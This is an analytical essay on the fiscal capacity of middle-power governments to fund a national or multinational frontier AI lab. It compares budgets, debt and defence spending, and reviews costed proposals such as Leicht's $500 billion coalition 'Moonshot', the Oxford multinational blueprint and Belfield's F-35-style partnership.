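Most governments could raise far more for AI than they have budgeted. How much more depends on the size of the economy, the share of it the government collects in taxes, and its existing debt. The table gives these figures for six middle powers, with defence spending for comparison.

| Country | GDP | Government revenue | Budget balance, share of GDP | Gross public debt, share of GDP | Defence spending, 2025 |
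|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5.33 trillion | $2.55 trillion (47.9% of GDP) | −3.8% | 65% | $114 billion (2.3% of GDP) |
| Japan | $4.46 trillion | $1.59 trillion (35.6%) | −2.0% | 204% | $62 billion (1.4%) |
| United Kingdom | $4.23 trillion | $1.69 trillion (40.0%) | −3.9% | 104% | $89 billion (2.4%) |
| India | $4.15 trillion | $0.88 trillion (21.2%) | −7.4% | about 80% | $92 billion (2.3%) |
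| Canada | $2.34 trillion | $0.98 trillion (41.9%) | −2.7% | 111% | $38 billion (1.6%) |
| South Korea | $1.84 trillion | $0.44 trillion (23.8%) | −1.5% | 54% | $48 billion (2.6%) |

The revenue shares, balances and debt ratios are 2026 projections that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in April, except for India's debt, which is a rounded estimate. The defence figures come from SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military spending. The GDP figures for Germany, Japan and the UK are IMF projections taken from Farming Portal's *The World’s Largest Economies in 2026*. Those for Canada and South Korea are for 2025 and come from dividing defence spending by its share of GDP, so they could be off by about 3 percent.

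The figure for India's GDP is a newer IMF estimate, given in Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026*, and is 8 percent below the IMF's October 2025 projection. Such a revision matters for an AI programme because Nvidia and the American cloud companies charge in dollars, even if a country can hire its own engineers cheaply.

Revenue here covers every level of government, including social security funds. The national treasury that would pay for an AI programme controls less than this, especially in federal countries such as Germany, Canada and India.

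India's economy is about the same size as the UK's, but British governments collect almost twice as much revenue. India also spends about 5.5 percent of GDP on net interest, more than a quarter of its revenue. South Korea has the lowest debt and the smallest deficit of the six, but also the smallest economy.

Gross debt can make a government look poorer than it is. Canada's gross debt is 111 percent of GDP, but only 10 percent if you subtract the financial assets its governments own, though much of that money is in public pension funds and ministers can't spend it. Japan owes twice its GDP, yet its net interest bill is only 0.3 percent of GDP this year. IMF projections imply that the bill will reach 1.7 percent by 2031, an increase as large, relative to GDP, as Japan's defence budget.

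### The Manhattan and Apollo shares

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI what the US government could build if it gave AI the same priority as its most famous technology projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP at its peak, or about $122 billion at today's GDP. NASA received about 0.8 percent at the peak of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion on the same basis.

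The same shares would yield much less in a smaller economy:

| Country | 0.4% of GDP (Manhattan) | 0.8% of GDP (Apollo) | 0.8% of GDP for four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $21 billion | $43 billion | $170 billion |
| Japan | $18 billion | $36 billion | $143 billion |
| United Kingdom | $17 billion | $34 billion | $135 billion |
| India | $17 billion | $33 billion | $133 billion |
| Canada | $9 billion | $19 billion | $75 billion |
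| South Korea | $7 billion | $15 billion | $59 billion |

At the Manhattan share, the four largest economies could each more than cover a programme costing $10 billion a year. Canada would be slightly short and South Korea about a quarter short. At the Apollo share, all six could cover it, and the four largest could each reach at least the low end of the $27 billion to $36 billion a year estimated earlier for Anthropic.

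South Korea's 2026 AI budget of about $7 billion is already close to the Manhattan share, though little of it is for training a frontier model.

Berg and Ho also convert money into computing. They assume that 80 percent of the budget goes on hardware and that chips deliver 30 percent more performance per dollar each year. After three years, all the chips are used for a single 100-day training run, at 40 percent utilisation and in fast 8-bit arithmetic. At $244 billion a year, the run would reach about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP. If that result is scaled down to Germany's $43 billion a year, the run would be about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, or forty times the estimated size of Grok 4's. South Korea's $15 billion a year would pay for a run fourteen times the size of Grok 4's.

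Those are upper limits, because the calculation leaves no chips for experiments and ignores the higher prices that such a large buyer would cause. Berg and Ho explicitly assume ample investment and political support, which a middle power can't assume. They also warn that a lab needs time for trial runs before it can scale up so far. A state that saved its chips for one enormous run would have no results for three years, and its researchers would then have to get the largest run in history right on the first attempt.

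Shares of GDP also hide how much harder the same project is for a smaller country. A cluster costs about the same in Seoul as in Texas, so the $122 billion that is 0.4 percent of US GDP would be 6.6 percent of South Korea's. Both American figures are peaks, so they are a poor guide to what a democracy will pay year after year.

### Four years of a frontier programme

Suppose that a government starts with an annual programme cost of $10 billion. That is twice what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, but only about a third of what Anthropic's programme probably costs now. Over four years, the total depends almost entirely on growth:

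- With no growth, the programme costs $40 billion.
- If the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, the historical rate for final training runs, it costs about $230 billion.
- If the cost grows fourfold a year, like Anthropic's compute bill, it costs $850 billion.

Each cell in the next table gives one year's cost on the 2.4-fold path, first as a percentage of GDP and then of government revenue. The first column also applies to every year of the flat programme.

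| Country | Year 1: $10 billion | Year 2: $24 billion | Year 3: $58 billion | Year 4: $138 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.9 | 1.1 / 2.3 | 2.6 / 5.4 |
| Japan | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 8.7 |
| United Kingdom | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 1.4 | 1.4 / 3.4 | 3.3 / 8.2 |
| India | 0.2 / 1.1 | 0.6 / 2.7 | 1.4 / 6.5 | 3.3 / 16 |
| Canada | 0.4 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 2.4 | 2.5 / 5.9 | 5.9 / 14 |
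| South Korea | 0.5 / 2.3 | 1.3 / 5.5 | 3.1 / 13 | 7.5 / 32 |

The fourfold path starts from the same first year:

| Country | Year 2: $40 billion | Year 3: $160 billion | Year 4: $640 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.8 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 6.3 | 12 / 25 |
| Japan | 0.9 / 2.5 | 3.6 / 10 | 14 / 40 |
| United Kingdom | 0.9 / 2.4 | 3.8 / 9.5 | 15 / 38 |
| India | 1.0 / 4.5 | 3.9 / 18 | 15 / 73 |
| Canada | 1.7 / 4.1 | 6.8 / 16 | 27 / 65 |
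| South Korea | 2.2 / 9.1 | 8.7 / 37 | 35 / 146 |

Both tables hold GDP and revenue constant. If GDP and revenue grew by 5 percent a year in dollars, the shares in year four would be about a seventh lower, which wouldn't be enough to change which states could afford the spending.

Apollo's share of GDP and the country's own defence budget are reasonable warning lines, though there is no formula for when a programme becomes unaffordable. The flat programme stays below both in all six countries. On the 2.4-fold path, the cost passes Apollo's share in year two in Canada and South Korea, and in year three in Germany, Japan, the UK and India. In each country, it passes the defence budget one year later.

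On the fourfold path, every country except Germany passes Apollo's share in year two, and Germany falls just short. Canada would already be spending more on AI than on defence that year, and all six countries would be by year three. In year four, South Korea's programme would cost more than all its governments collect.

A government could borrow to get through the expensive years. Borrowing the full $230 billion of the 2.4-fold path would add about 4 percent of GDP to Germany's debt and 12 or 13 percent to South Korea's. At a rate of 4 percent, interest would cost about $9 billion a year, nearly as much as the programme's first year. The debt would also outlast the machines. A railway built with borrowed money is still there in thirty years, but a cluster is out of date in about five, and renting chips leaves the state with no asset.

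These results also depend on the assumed starting point. If a state had to start at $30 billion a year, close to Anthropic's estimated cost, even a flat programme would take 0.6 to 0.7 percent of GDP in each of the four largest economies. That is just below the Apollo programme's share of GDP at its peak, and the spending would continue indefinitely. The same programme would take 1.3 percent of GDP in Canada and 1.6 percent in South Korea.

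### Why neither extreme is a good forecast

No one can keep quadrupling their spending every year. After $640 billion in year four, the programme would cost $2.6 trillion in year five, nearly as much as SIPRI's estimate of world military spending in 2025, $2.9 trillion. In year eight it would cost more than the world's output. Anthropic has managed this rate because it started small and its revenue grew even faster, and it will have to slow down too. If a single lab spent $640 billion in a year, that would almost equal this year's combined capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

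A lab can also quadruple its computing without quadrupling its spending, because chips deliver more performance per dollar each year. If that improvement is 30 percent a year, as Berg and Ho assume, quadrupling computing in a year requires about 3.1 times as much spending. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 49 percent, it requires about 2.7 times as much.

The flat programme would instead fall behind the leader. Because chips improve, a constant $10 billion a year would buy two to three times as much computing in year four as in year one. A leader whose computing quadrupled each year would by then have 64 times as much as it started with. If the two started level, the state's lab would have between a nineteenth and a twenty-ninth of the leader's computing in year four.

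Z.ai's results on a far smaller budget show that computing power isn't the only thing that matters, so a programme with flat funding could probably sustain a competent fast follower. It would be unlikely to keep a lab at the frontier unless the leaders' budgets also stopped growing.

Growth in the leaders' spending will slow eventually, but this might not make it much easier for a mid-sized state to match them. If their annual programme costs levelled off at $138 billion, matching them would take 2.6 percent of GDP every year in Germany and 7.5 percent in South Korea, which is more than either country's defence budget.

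### Money that governments have found before

Emergency spending is the strongest evidence that governments could pay for at least the flat programme. Rodrigo Valdes, head of the IMF's fiscal department, says that governments have so far spent an average of about 0.5 percent of GDP on subsidies and tax cuts to contain this year's oil prices (Xinhua, *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges*, 2026). That share would be $27 billion in Germany and $9 billion in South Korea. Valdes adds that stopping prices from rising at all could cost 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP.

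The pandemic packages were far larger. Between 2019 and 2020, according to the IMF's tables, government spending rose by the equivalent of 2.4 percent of GDP in South Korea, 4.4 in India, 5.6 in Germany, 7.2 in Japan, 11.0 in the UK and 11.8 in Canada. Some of the increase came from the fall in GDP itself. But South Korea's increase, the smallest of the six, would be $44 billion at its present GDP, enough for all four years of the flat programme. Germany's would be about $300 billion, enough for all four years of the 2.4-fold path.

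Emergency spending has features that an AI programme lacks. The money went to voters and their employers, most of it stopped within two years, and governments borrowed it when interest rates were very low. They have mostly not repaid it. British public debt rose from 85 percent of GDP in 2019 to 105 percent in 2020 and is still 104 percent.

Defence is a closer comparison because it commits money for many years. Spain increased its military spending by 50 percent in 2025, or by about $13 billion after inflation. That increase is more than the flat programme costs in a year, and Spain's economy is smaller than Canada's. Canada added about $7 billion.

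Germany has gone furthest in changing its rules to allow more borrowing. Its constitutional "debt brake" limits the government's deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP, but since 2025 the limit has not applied to military spending above 1 percent of GDP. SIPRI considers this perhaps the most important of several reforms that let Germany borrow for defence. Germany has pledged to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on defence by 2029, which at this year's GDP would be $186 billion, or $72 billion more than in 2025. It also created a special €500 billion infrastructure fund to spend over twelve years.

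So Germany can find sums like those in year three of the 2.4-fold path when its politicians agree that the need is urgent. A government could plausibly pay for data centres from the infrastructure fund and argue that a cyber-defence model is military spending. A commercial, general-purpose lab would be harder to justify as either infrastructure or defence. The IMF's projections also already assume that Germany will use most of the fiscal room that the reform created.

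US allies will sometimes pay to duplicate an American service, as Europe did with satellite navigation. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, which the US government could deny to other countries in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Four years of the flat programme would cost a single state a sum of the same order. But a navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while a frontier AI programme would need to produce a better model every few months to stay useful.

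### Countries with savings

Norway doesn't need to borrow. The IMF puts its government's net financial assets at 164 percent of GDP, or about $840 billion, and the state fund that invests its oil income is worth considerably more because it also owns shares. Norway's expected budget surplus this year is 10.2 percent of GDP, or about $52 billion, and a $10 billion programme would use a fifth of that. Over four years, the 2.4-fold path would use more than a quarter of the net financial assets, and the fourfold path would use all of them.

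Norway's oil fund invests abroad by design, and the government's spending rule limits withdrawals to roughly the fund's expected long-run return. The country already spends part of its oil money on ordinary public services, and without oil income its budget would have a deficit of 12.5 percent of non-oil GDP. A lab would therefore have to compete with hospitals for funding there too.

Not all Gulf states run budget surpluses. The IMF's April projections for 2026 show surpluses of 27.6 percent of GDP in Kuwait and 4.9 percent in the United Arab Emirates, but deficits of about 3.5 percent in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Without investment income, Kuwait would also have a small deficit. Saudi Arabia's projected deficit is about $45 billion, so it would have to sell assets, borrow more or cut other spending to fund an AI programme. War in the Middle East makes all these projections less certain than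 usual.

A large fund makes a frontier programme possible in a way that ordinary revenue doesn't, because its managers can commit money for ten years and suppliers will believe them. But the managers also have to justify the spending as an investment. A fund that wants a return from AI can buy shares in an existing lab, which is less risky than founding one but gives the country little control over the models.

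### Debt, rules and other claims on the money

Starting a large new programme would go against the IMF's current advice to governments. In October, the IMF urged advanced economies and others to cut spending, deficits and debt, and warned that delay would make this harder (AsiaOne, *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation*, 2026). Government bond yields, which set the cost of new borrowing, were at multi-decade highs (Hashim and Girault, *Advanced economies must 'act now' to lower debt as bond yields spike*, 2026). The IMF calculates that interest payments rose from 2 percent to nearly 3 percent of world GDP in four years, as governments replaced old loans with more expensive ones.

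李 (2026) reports in *IMF警告：发达经济体赤字创2021年来新高，财政整顿迫在眉睫* that private borrowing for AI infrastructure is adding to the upward pressure on interest rates from public debt and inflation. Governments in advanced economies will borrow 5.2 percent of GDP this year, the most since 2021. A state that borrowed to compete with the hyperscalers would pay higher interest partly because of the hyperscalers' own borrowing.

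Spending $10 billion would still not threaten the solvency of Germany or Japan. It would widen either country's deficit by about 0.2 percent of GDP, less than the error in a typical forecast. Fiscal rules and existing spending commitments would constrain either government long before the bond market did.

Germany's debt brake limits borrowing to 0.35 percent of GDP, or about $19 billion. If the lab didn't count as defence or infrastructure, the flat programme would use more than half of that allowance, and the second year of the 2.4-fold path would exceed it. The government would have to raise taxes or cut other spending.

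The UK is trying to reduce its deficit, which the IMF projects will fall from 3.9 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.6 percent in 2028. A programme that started this year on the 2.4-fold path would cost 1.4 percent of GDP by 2028 and cancel the whole improvement. British taxpayers are already paying for the deficit reduction, with government revenue due to rise from 38.3 percent of GDP in 2025 to 42.1 percent in 2031.

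Canada's main difficulty is defence spending. NATO members agreed in 2025 to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on core defence by 2035. Raising Canada's share from 1.6 percent to that level would cost another $44 billion a year at its present GDP, more than four times the cost of the flat programme.

South Korea has more room than the others to raise taxes. Increasing revenue from 23.8 to 24.3 percent of GDP would nearly pay for the flat programme, and the country would still collect half the share of GDP that Germany does. But its population is ageing fast, and Valdes lists pensions and healthcare among the pressures on public budgets, along with defence and climate investment. The IMF already expects South Korean debt to rise from 54 to 63 percent of GDP by 2031. Japan is also ageing and has a much larger debt to refinance.

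India is in the weakest position of the six. Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warns that debt leaves much of the developing world with limited room for extra spending, and that governments often measure the full budgetary cost of AI industrial policies poorly. Sirimanne and Tesfachew, in *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, point out that wages and debt service take up to 80 percent of public spending in many developing economies. India could find $10 billion, just over 1 percent of its revenue. But that is nearly seventy times what its AI mission has budgeted each year for computing and models, and the mission has struggled to spend even that smaller amount.

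Some of the cost never appears in a budget because it takes the form of tax breaks, and a government may give up far more in taxes than it reports in AI grants. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* discusses tax breaks for data centres, including a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. It warns that countries competing to offer them could strain their public finances further while companies keep much of the return.

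### What else the money could do

A state that can raise $10 billion a year still has to decide whether it should spend the money on a model. Christoph's three questions for finance ministries are relevant to that decision. They cover the national objective, the bargaining power and the next-best use of the money.

A frontier programme could meet the test of having a clear objective. Since the export order of June 2026, a minister can name a specific danger, losing access to the newest models overnight, and explain how a national lab would reduce it.

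Bargaining power is harder to show. In Christoph's account, leverage comes from holding something that others can't do without, and a capability that many others have provides none. A model half a year behind the frontier, competing with Chinese models that anyone can download, would give its owner almost no leverage over Washington or Beijing. A frontier model might give it more, but the flat programme probably wouldn't produce one. This test may be too strict, because insurance is worth buying even if it gives no power over anybody. But a government that only wants insurance should compare the cost of a national lab with the cost of running somebody else's open-weight model on its own machines.

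The third test is opportunity cost, which varies a good deal between countries. The flat programme would cost the equivalent of 9 percent of Germany's defence budget, 11 percent of the UK's and India's, 16 percent of Japan's, 21 percent of South Korea's and 27 percent of Canada's. For comparison, the United States allocated $9.9 billion in 2025 to its new class of nuclear-armed submarines. A Canadian minister would have to justify spending the equivalent of more than a quarter of the defence budget on a model that becomes outdated within a year.

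Much of the benefit of AI also comes from using it, which doesn't require owning a lab. A tax office, for example, can rent a model to help it collect more revenue. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports an estimate from the credit-rating agency Moody's, based on IMF data, that digital tools using AI could raise tax revenue by up to 1.3 percent of GDP in countries with weak enforcement. If India achieved a quarter of that, it would collect about $13 billion more a year. Moody's cautions that governments should not expect an immediate windfall, because the costs come first.

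Christoph's rule is that a state should fund a capability at home only when the leverage it creates is worth more than the next-best use of the money. Otherwise, the state should share the capability with neighbours or buy it on terms that allow a change of supplier. Contracts with several suppliers preserve that freedom for a fraction of the cost of building at home, provided the government has tested switching between them. Such contracts wouldn't have kept Anthropic's newest models running in June, but they would have let a ministry switch to another company's model the same evening. They would not help if an order covered every American lab, and how much a state should pay to guard against that depends on how likely its finance minister thinks such an order is.

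## Costed proposals for a publicly funded frontier model

Many people have called for a public frontier lab, but few have estimated its cost. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht adds up seven kinds of spending and arrives at about $500 billion over four years. No government has pledged any of this money. Leicht published the essay in June 2026, within days of the US export order on Anthropic's newest models. He expected some readers to treat it as a plan and others to see its price as proof that the plan was hopeless.

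### What the $500 billion would buy

| Item | Cost over four years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in data centres using 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion | A guess from one major American lab's building plans |
| Political support | $80 billion | A guess at the order of magnitude |
| Staff | $65 billion | Speculation, in Leicht's own word, with a sum for each group |
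| Rented computing and existing public supercomputers | $25 billion | A guess, informed by the rent Anthropic pays for one cluster |
| Existing AI companies | $25 billion | About half the sector, at close to its current valuation |
| Electricity and grids | $13 billion | A guess without workings |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion | A guess for the first 18 months |
| Total | $486–511 billion | |

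The items add up to about $500 billion. All of them are guesses, and Leicht says he isn't an expert on chips or data centres, which make up more than half the total. He is reasonably confident only of the order of magnitude.

Leicht's price for the data centres works out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the building. At the $30 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI considers typical, the same capacity would cost $150 billion to $180 billion, and the whole project $360 billion to $390 billion. The premium he allows for inexperience is therefore about a quarter of his total.

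The staff budget contains two slips. Leicht allows $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 other staff, and $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would forfeit by leaving American labs. These add up to $62.5 billion, not the $65 billion he gives. At the $5 million to $8 million a year he suggests, the senior researchers would cost $3 billion to $4.8 billion over four years, not $10 billion. Correcting both slips would lower the proposal's total cost by at most 2 percent.

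It matters more whether 3,000 people need to earn an average of $3.3 million a year. The full staff budget is about $16 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026. The figure looks generous even for a lab that must pay in cash instead of shares.

The electricity allowance, however, looks too small. Leicht sets aside $10 billion for grids and power generation and $3 billion for the electricity itself. Drawing five gigawatts continuously would cost about $3.7 billion a year at the American price used earlier, and many European businesses pay higher prices.

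The $80 billion for political support, which Leicht calls "a package of bribes", would fund cheaper electricity for households and industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and dividends for people the project harms. Finance ministries would have to raise this money, but most of it would go to the coalition's own citizens, so it would be less of a loss to their economies than money spent on imported chips.

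Leicht leaves out interest. If the coalition borrowed $500 billion evenly over four years at 4 percent, interest would add about $40 billion by the end of the fourth year and $20 billion each year after that. He also includes no item for training data or replacing outdated chips.

But the coalition would still own assets at the end. Leicht suggests that governments hold shares in the lab, as European states did in the aircraft maker Airbus, and sell some of them if it succeeds. If the lab failed, they could rent out its computers, as xAI now rents a cluster to Anthropic.

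The total is $125 billion a year, including roughly $80 billion for computing and power. Despite the guesswork involved, that is about the right size for a leading lab, since Anthropic's commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year.

### Dividing the bill

Leicht thinks governments could quickly assemble a core coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. He would like Britain, Japan and South Korea to join but doubts they would risk their relations with Washington. The next table shows how the burden changes with membership.

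| Contributors | Combined GDP | $125 billion a year as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Germany alone | $5.3 trillion | 2.3% |
| EU, Canada and Australia | $26 trillion | 0.48% |
| Canada, Australia and EU states with half the EU's GDP | $15 trillion | 0.82% |
| EU, Canada, Australia, UK, Japan and South Korea | $37 trillion | 0.34% |

These figures are based on rounded GDP estimates of $22 trillion for the EU and $1.9 trillion for Australia. If the core coalition's combined GDP were 10 percent higher or lower, its burden would be between 0.43 and 0.53 percent.

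If the core members paid in proportion to GDP, the EU would owe about $105 billion a year, Canada $11 billion and Australia $9 billion. Germany's part of the EU share would be about $25 billion, roughly half the average annual spending planned for its special infrastructure fund.

The coalition could afford this. The project would cost 0.48 percent of GDP a year for four years. Governments have spent about that much on average this year to soften the rise in oil prices. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a slightly smaller share of the US economy. If EU states with half the bloc's GDP stayed out, the cost to the remaining members would rise to the share of GDP that the US spent on the Apollo programme at its peak.

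But the sums are far larger than anything these governments have offered for AI. The EU's share over four years would be about 36 times the maximum public funding in its gigafactory tender. Canada's would be nearly 40 times the annual funding rate of its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy.

Leicht also wants the money much sooner than governments usually provide it. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, that members should commit their money on the first day and have no way to get it back. If they handed over the full $500 billion, their legislatures would have to authorise 1.9 percent of a year's GDP at once. An annual contribution is easier to pass, but each budget vote gives a member another chance to leave.

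Leicht proposes a cheaper membership for countries outside the core. They would pay for guaranteed access to the models but have no vote on how to run the project. This would raise money without slowing decisions, but a government that has just lost access to American models because of a decision it didn't make might want a vote.

### Why Leicht wants all or nothing

Leicht gives two reasons why a single state could not build a publicly funded frontier model. The first is the cost, and the figures mostly support him, since Germany would have to spend more each year than its entire 2025 defence budget. The second is that the United States could respond with tariffs or by withholding intelligence, and he thinks only a bloc of countries could hope to resist that pressure.

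Leicht expects finance ministries to pay most of the cost for the first four years, because the coalition's venture capital markets could not fund a project this large even together. Established companies might contribute later in return for exclusive access or models adapted to their needs. Pension and sovereign wealth funds could also invest, but he wants governments to guarantee private investments where necessary, so taxpayers would bear much of that risk too.

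He rejects cheaper versions because they would not protect anyone in the situation that justifies the project, where the best models bring a decisive advantage and the US government decides who may use them. He argues that countries would do better to import models and spend the money on using them well if access stays open, and that a second-rate model would be little help if it closes. He accuses the European Commission of repeatedly weakening ambitious ideas until they no longer serve their purpose.

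Leicht expects the full version to produce a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening, and a frontier model about two years after the launch. By then the coalition would have spent roughly half the money. He also expects the coalition to keep subsidising the lab afterwards, since a lead in AI lasts only about three months and the project would have few paying customers.

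Leicht doesn't think any of this will happen. He told 80,000 Hours that probably no treasury would happily buy its share, because there is no business case and the United States could disrupt the project. He would still rather try trading data centres for guaranteed access to American models. He would change his mind if there were real political will for the project and the United States also refused to make such trades or to let allies have chips even for data centres useful to both sides.

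In an interview with Reed, who dates the recording to 19 June 2026, Leicht said that a six-month delay would raise the project's price by at least $100 billion, and that by the time governments had agreed to $600 billion they would need about $1 trillion. He expected chips to become harder to buy, American labs to become less willing to sell access to their coding agents, and Washington to take the project more seriously.

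Those six months have nearly passed. At $600 billion over four years, the core coalition would pay 0.57 percent of GDP a year, and at $1 trillion, 0.95 percent. The two totals were spoken estimates with no calculation behind them, but they are not obviously too high. An increase of $100 billion in six months is annual growth of 44 percent, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing three- to fourfold.

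### Other proposals, other prices

Published prices for a public model range from $8 million to hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they cover different things.

| Proposal | Price | What the price covers | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht | About $500 billion | Four years of building and running a frontier lab | Mostly the treasuries of a coalition |
| Oxford blueprint | $6.6 billion and $20.6 billion | One leading training run and one leading cluster in 2028 | A partnership of mid-sized states |
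| US-led partnership | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Infrastructure for a very large run around 2030 | The US, its allies, companies and investors |
| Brazil and Mexico study | $8–14 million | Hardware and electricity for one run far below the frontier | Brazil or Mexico alone |

#### The Oxford blueprint

The most optimistic of these proposals is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They conclude that mid-sized states could probably produce a frontier model within a few years by pooling the computers they have, are planning or could soon obtain. They add that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment, and they think none of these states alone could sustain a programme without something like a wartime economy.

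Rough arithmetic supports both parts of that conclusion. In October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues counted the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in the G7 countries other than the United States, and more than a million in the United States. If engineers could link all of the non-US capacity, it would take about seven months to complete the training run in the earlier worked example, which is about the size of Grok 4's.

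The blueprint also relies on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If those were H100s, 500,000 of them could finish the same run in 33 days. But at $2 per chip-hour, the $6.6 billion leading run that the blueprint projects for 2028 would occupy them for about nine months. The 2027 date looks optimistic, since the European Commission invited bids only in July 2026.

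The blueprint's projections start from $480 million for training Grok 4 and $3 billion for the cluster that trained its predecessor. They assume that the cost of a training run grows 2.4-fold a year and the cost of a cluster 1.9-fold, so the leading cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion. Costs have risen faster than this. xAI's Colossus 2 already has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which would cost $30 billion even at $20,000 per H100 equivalent, half the price used earlier.

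Abecassis and colleagues say their figures cover single runs and single clusters, and that a leading lab may pay for several in a year. They give no annual budget for the partnership, so finance ministers can't use the blueprint to work out their contributions. It is more useful for deciding how to share the costs. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff and receive proportional rights to use the models, an idea adapted from the particle-physics laboratory CERN.

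A shorter version of the argument, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many countries share the model, so it makes sense for them to split that cost and each pay for their own use. The analogy works well for a single model, but a frontier lab has to train a new one every few months, and running the models is also expensive.

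Abecassis and colleagues disagree most with Leicht about what a failed attempt would leave behind. They say in their blueprint that the investment is not all-or-nothing, because even a partnership that failed to reach the frontier would train experts, collect data and leave useful infrastructure. Leicht thinks it would leave a lab that chases subsidies. Both could be right, since the benefits in the blueprint are real but governments could buy most of them for far less than the price of a frontier lab.

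They also differ on recruitment. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and hope that good salaries and an ethical mission would bring many of them home. But the 87 include foreign-born researchers now settled in American labs, and Leicht expects that recruiting them would require very high pay.

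#### A partnership led by the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that allies join an American project instead of building their own. He bases the proposal on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin developed the aircraft with money from several allied governments. Each government's contribution determined its tier, and the tier determined how much technology it received, which contracts it could bid for and when it got the aircraft.

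Belfield thinks a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030, and that the data centre for it would cost an amount comparable to the F-35's initial cost, which he puts at $400 billion. The run would be about 200 times the size of Grok 4's and need 5 gigawatts of power, close to Leicht's figure for his whole project. Belfield admits that the F-35 is also notorious for delays and rising costs.

Belfield would begin with a pilot. The partners would agree to buy next-generation chips before Nvidia or another designer had produced them, build one cluster and train one model. They would pay for a larger cluster only if the pilot went well. Private investors would cover part of the cost, and several governments would share the public debt, which he thinks might lower the interest rate by spreading lenders' risk.

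American participation would remove the danger of a US chip embargo and reduce each ally's cost. It would not protect the allies from losing access, because the clusters would be in the United States and the US government would probably make the final decisions. Belfield wrote before the export order made allies worry about losing access, and his main concern was making AI development safer and more legitimate. He regards a project by the allies alone as a second-best option that might persuade the US government to include them.

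#### A model for $8 million to $14 million

In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) examine what Brazil or Mexico could train alone. They estimate that buying and powering enough H100s for a training run of 3×10²⁴ FLOP, the size of DeepSeek-V3's, would cost $8 million to $14 million. Older A100 chips would be cheaper individually, but the country would need so many more that the total would be $19 million to $32 million.

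The lower price in each range comes from training for 150 days instead of 90, which requires fewer chips. Malagon and colleagues recommend the longer run to governments that can't get many chips. It would suit a ministry that wants a model for schools or administrative work, but would delay a lab racing competitors by two months.

Their estimate assumes that the H100s run at 55 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. By their formula, the job takes about 750,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek's reported cost of less than $6 million corresponds to nearly 3 million chip-hours at $2 each, so a Brazilian team that was only as efficient as DeepSeek would need almost four times as many chips. The hardware would cost about $30 million to $50 million, still just below the $52 million that Malagon and colleagues treat as affordable, based on a Mexican internet programme.

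The estimate also leaves out staff, experiments, data and failed runs. Malagon and colleagues say the result would not be a frontier model, and the training run would be less than a hundredth the size of Grok 4's. The study is sensible, but citing its $8 million figure as the price of competing with Anthropic would be a misuse, because the study addresses a different question.

### Bargaining before building

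Some of Leicht's critics would have a coalition bargain for American models before trying to build its own. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that middle powers pool the parts of the supply chain that American companies depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes specialised memory, Japan makes other chipmaking equipment, and Canada and Norway have energy. If the bargaining failed, the same coalition could still launch Leicht's project.

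guywj concedes that ASML alone has given the Netherlands almost no leverage, because Washington can retaliate in defence, finance and trade. The United States could also persuade members to leave one by one. But Leicht's coalition could break up in the same way, after spending far more.

On Leicht's numbers, a short attempt at bargaining looks worthwhile. Suppose it takes six months and raises the project's price from $500 billion to $600 billion. Counting only the money, the delay pays off if bargaining has more than a one-in-six chance of making the project unnecessary. If bargaining continues until the price reaches $1 trillion, the chance has to be better than even.

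Bargaining first could also weaken the coalition's later threats, even if guywj is right that its members could reuse their institutions. Leicht would use the same supply-chain threats to stop Washington from withholding chips. If the coalition had already threatened to cut off ASML's machines and backed down, a second threat would carry little weight.

Leicht prefers a version of this strategy. A country that built a gigawatt of data centres within two years could ask a lab for access on the same terms as American customers. The lab would then have a reason to lobby Washington on that country's behalf. This would protect commercial access better than it would protect access to models that the US government regards as dangerous. For those models, countries would also have to meet American security standards.

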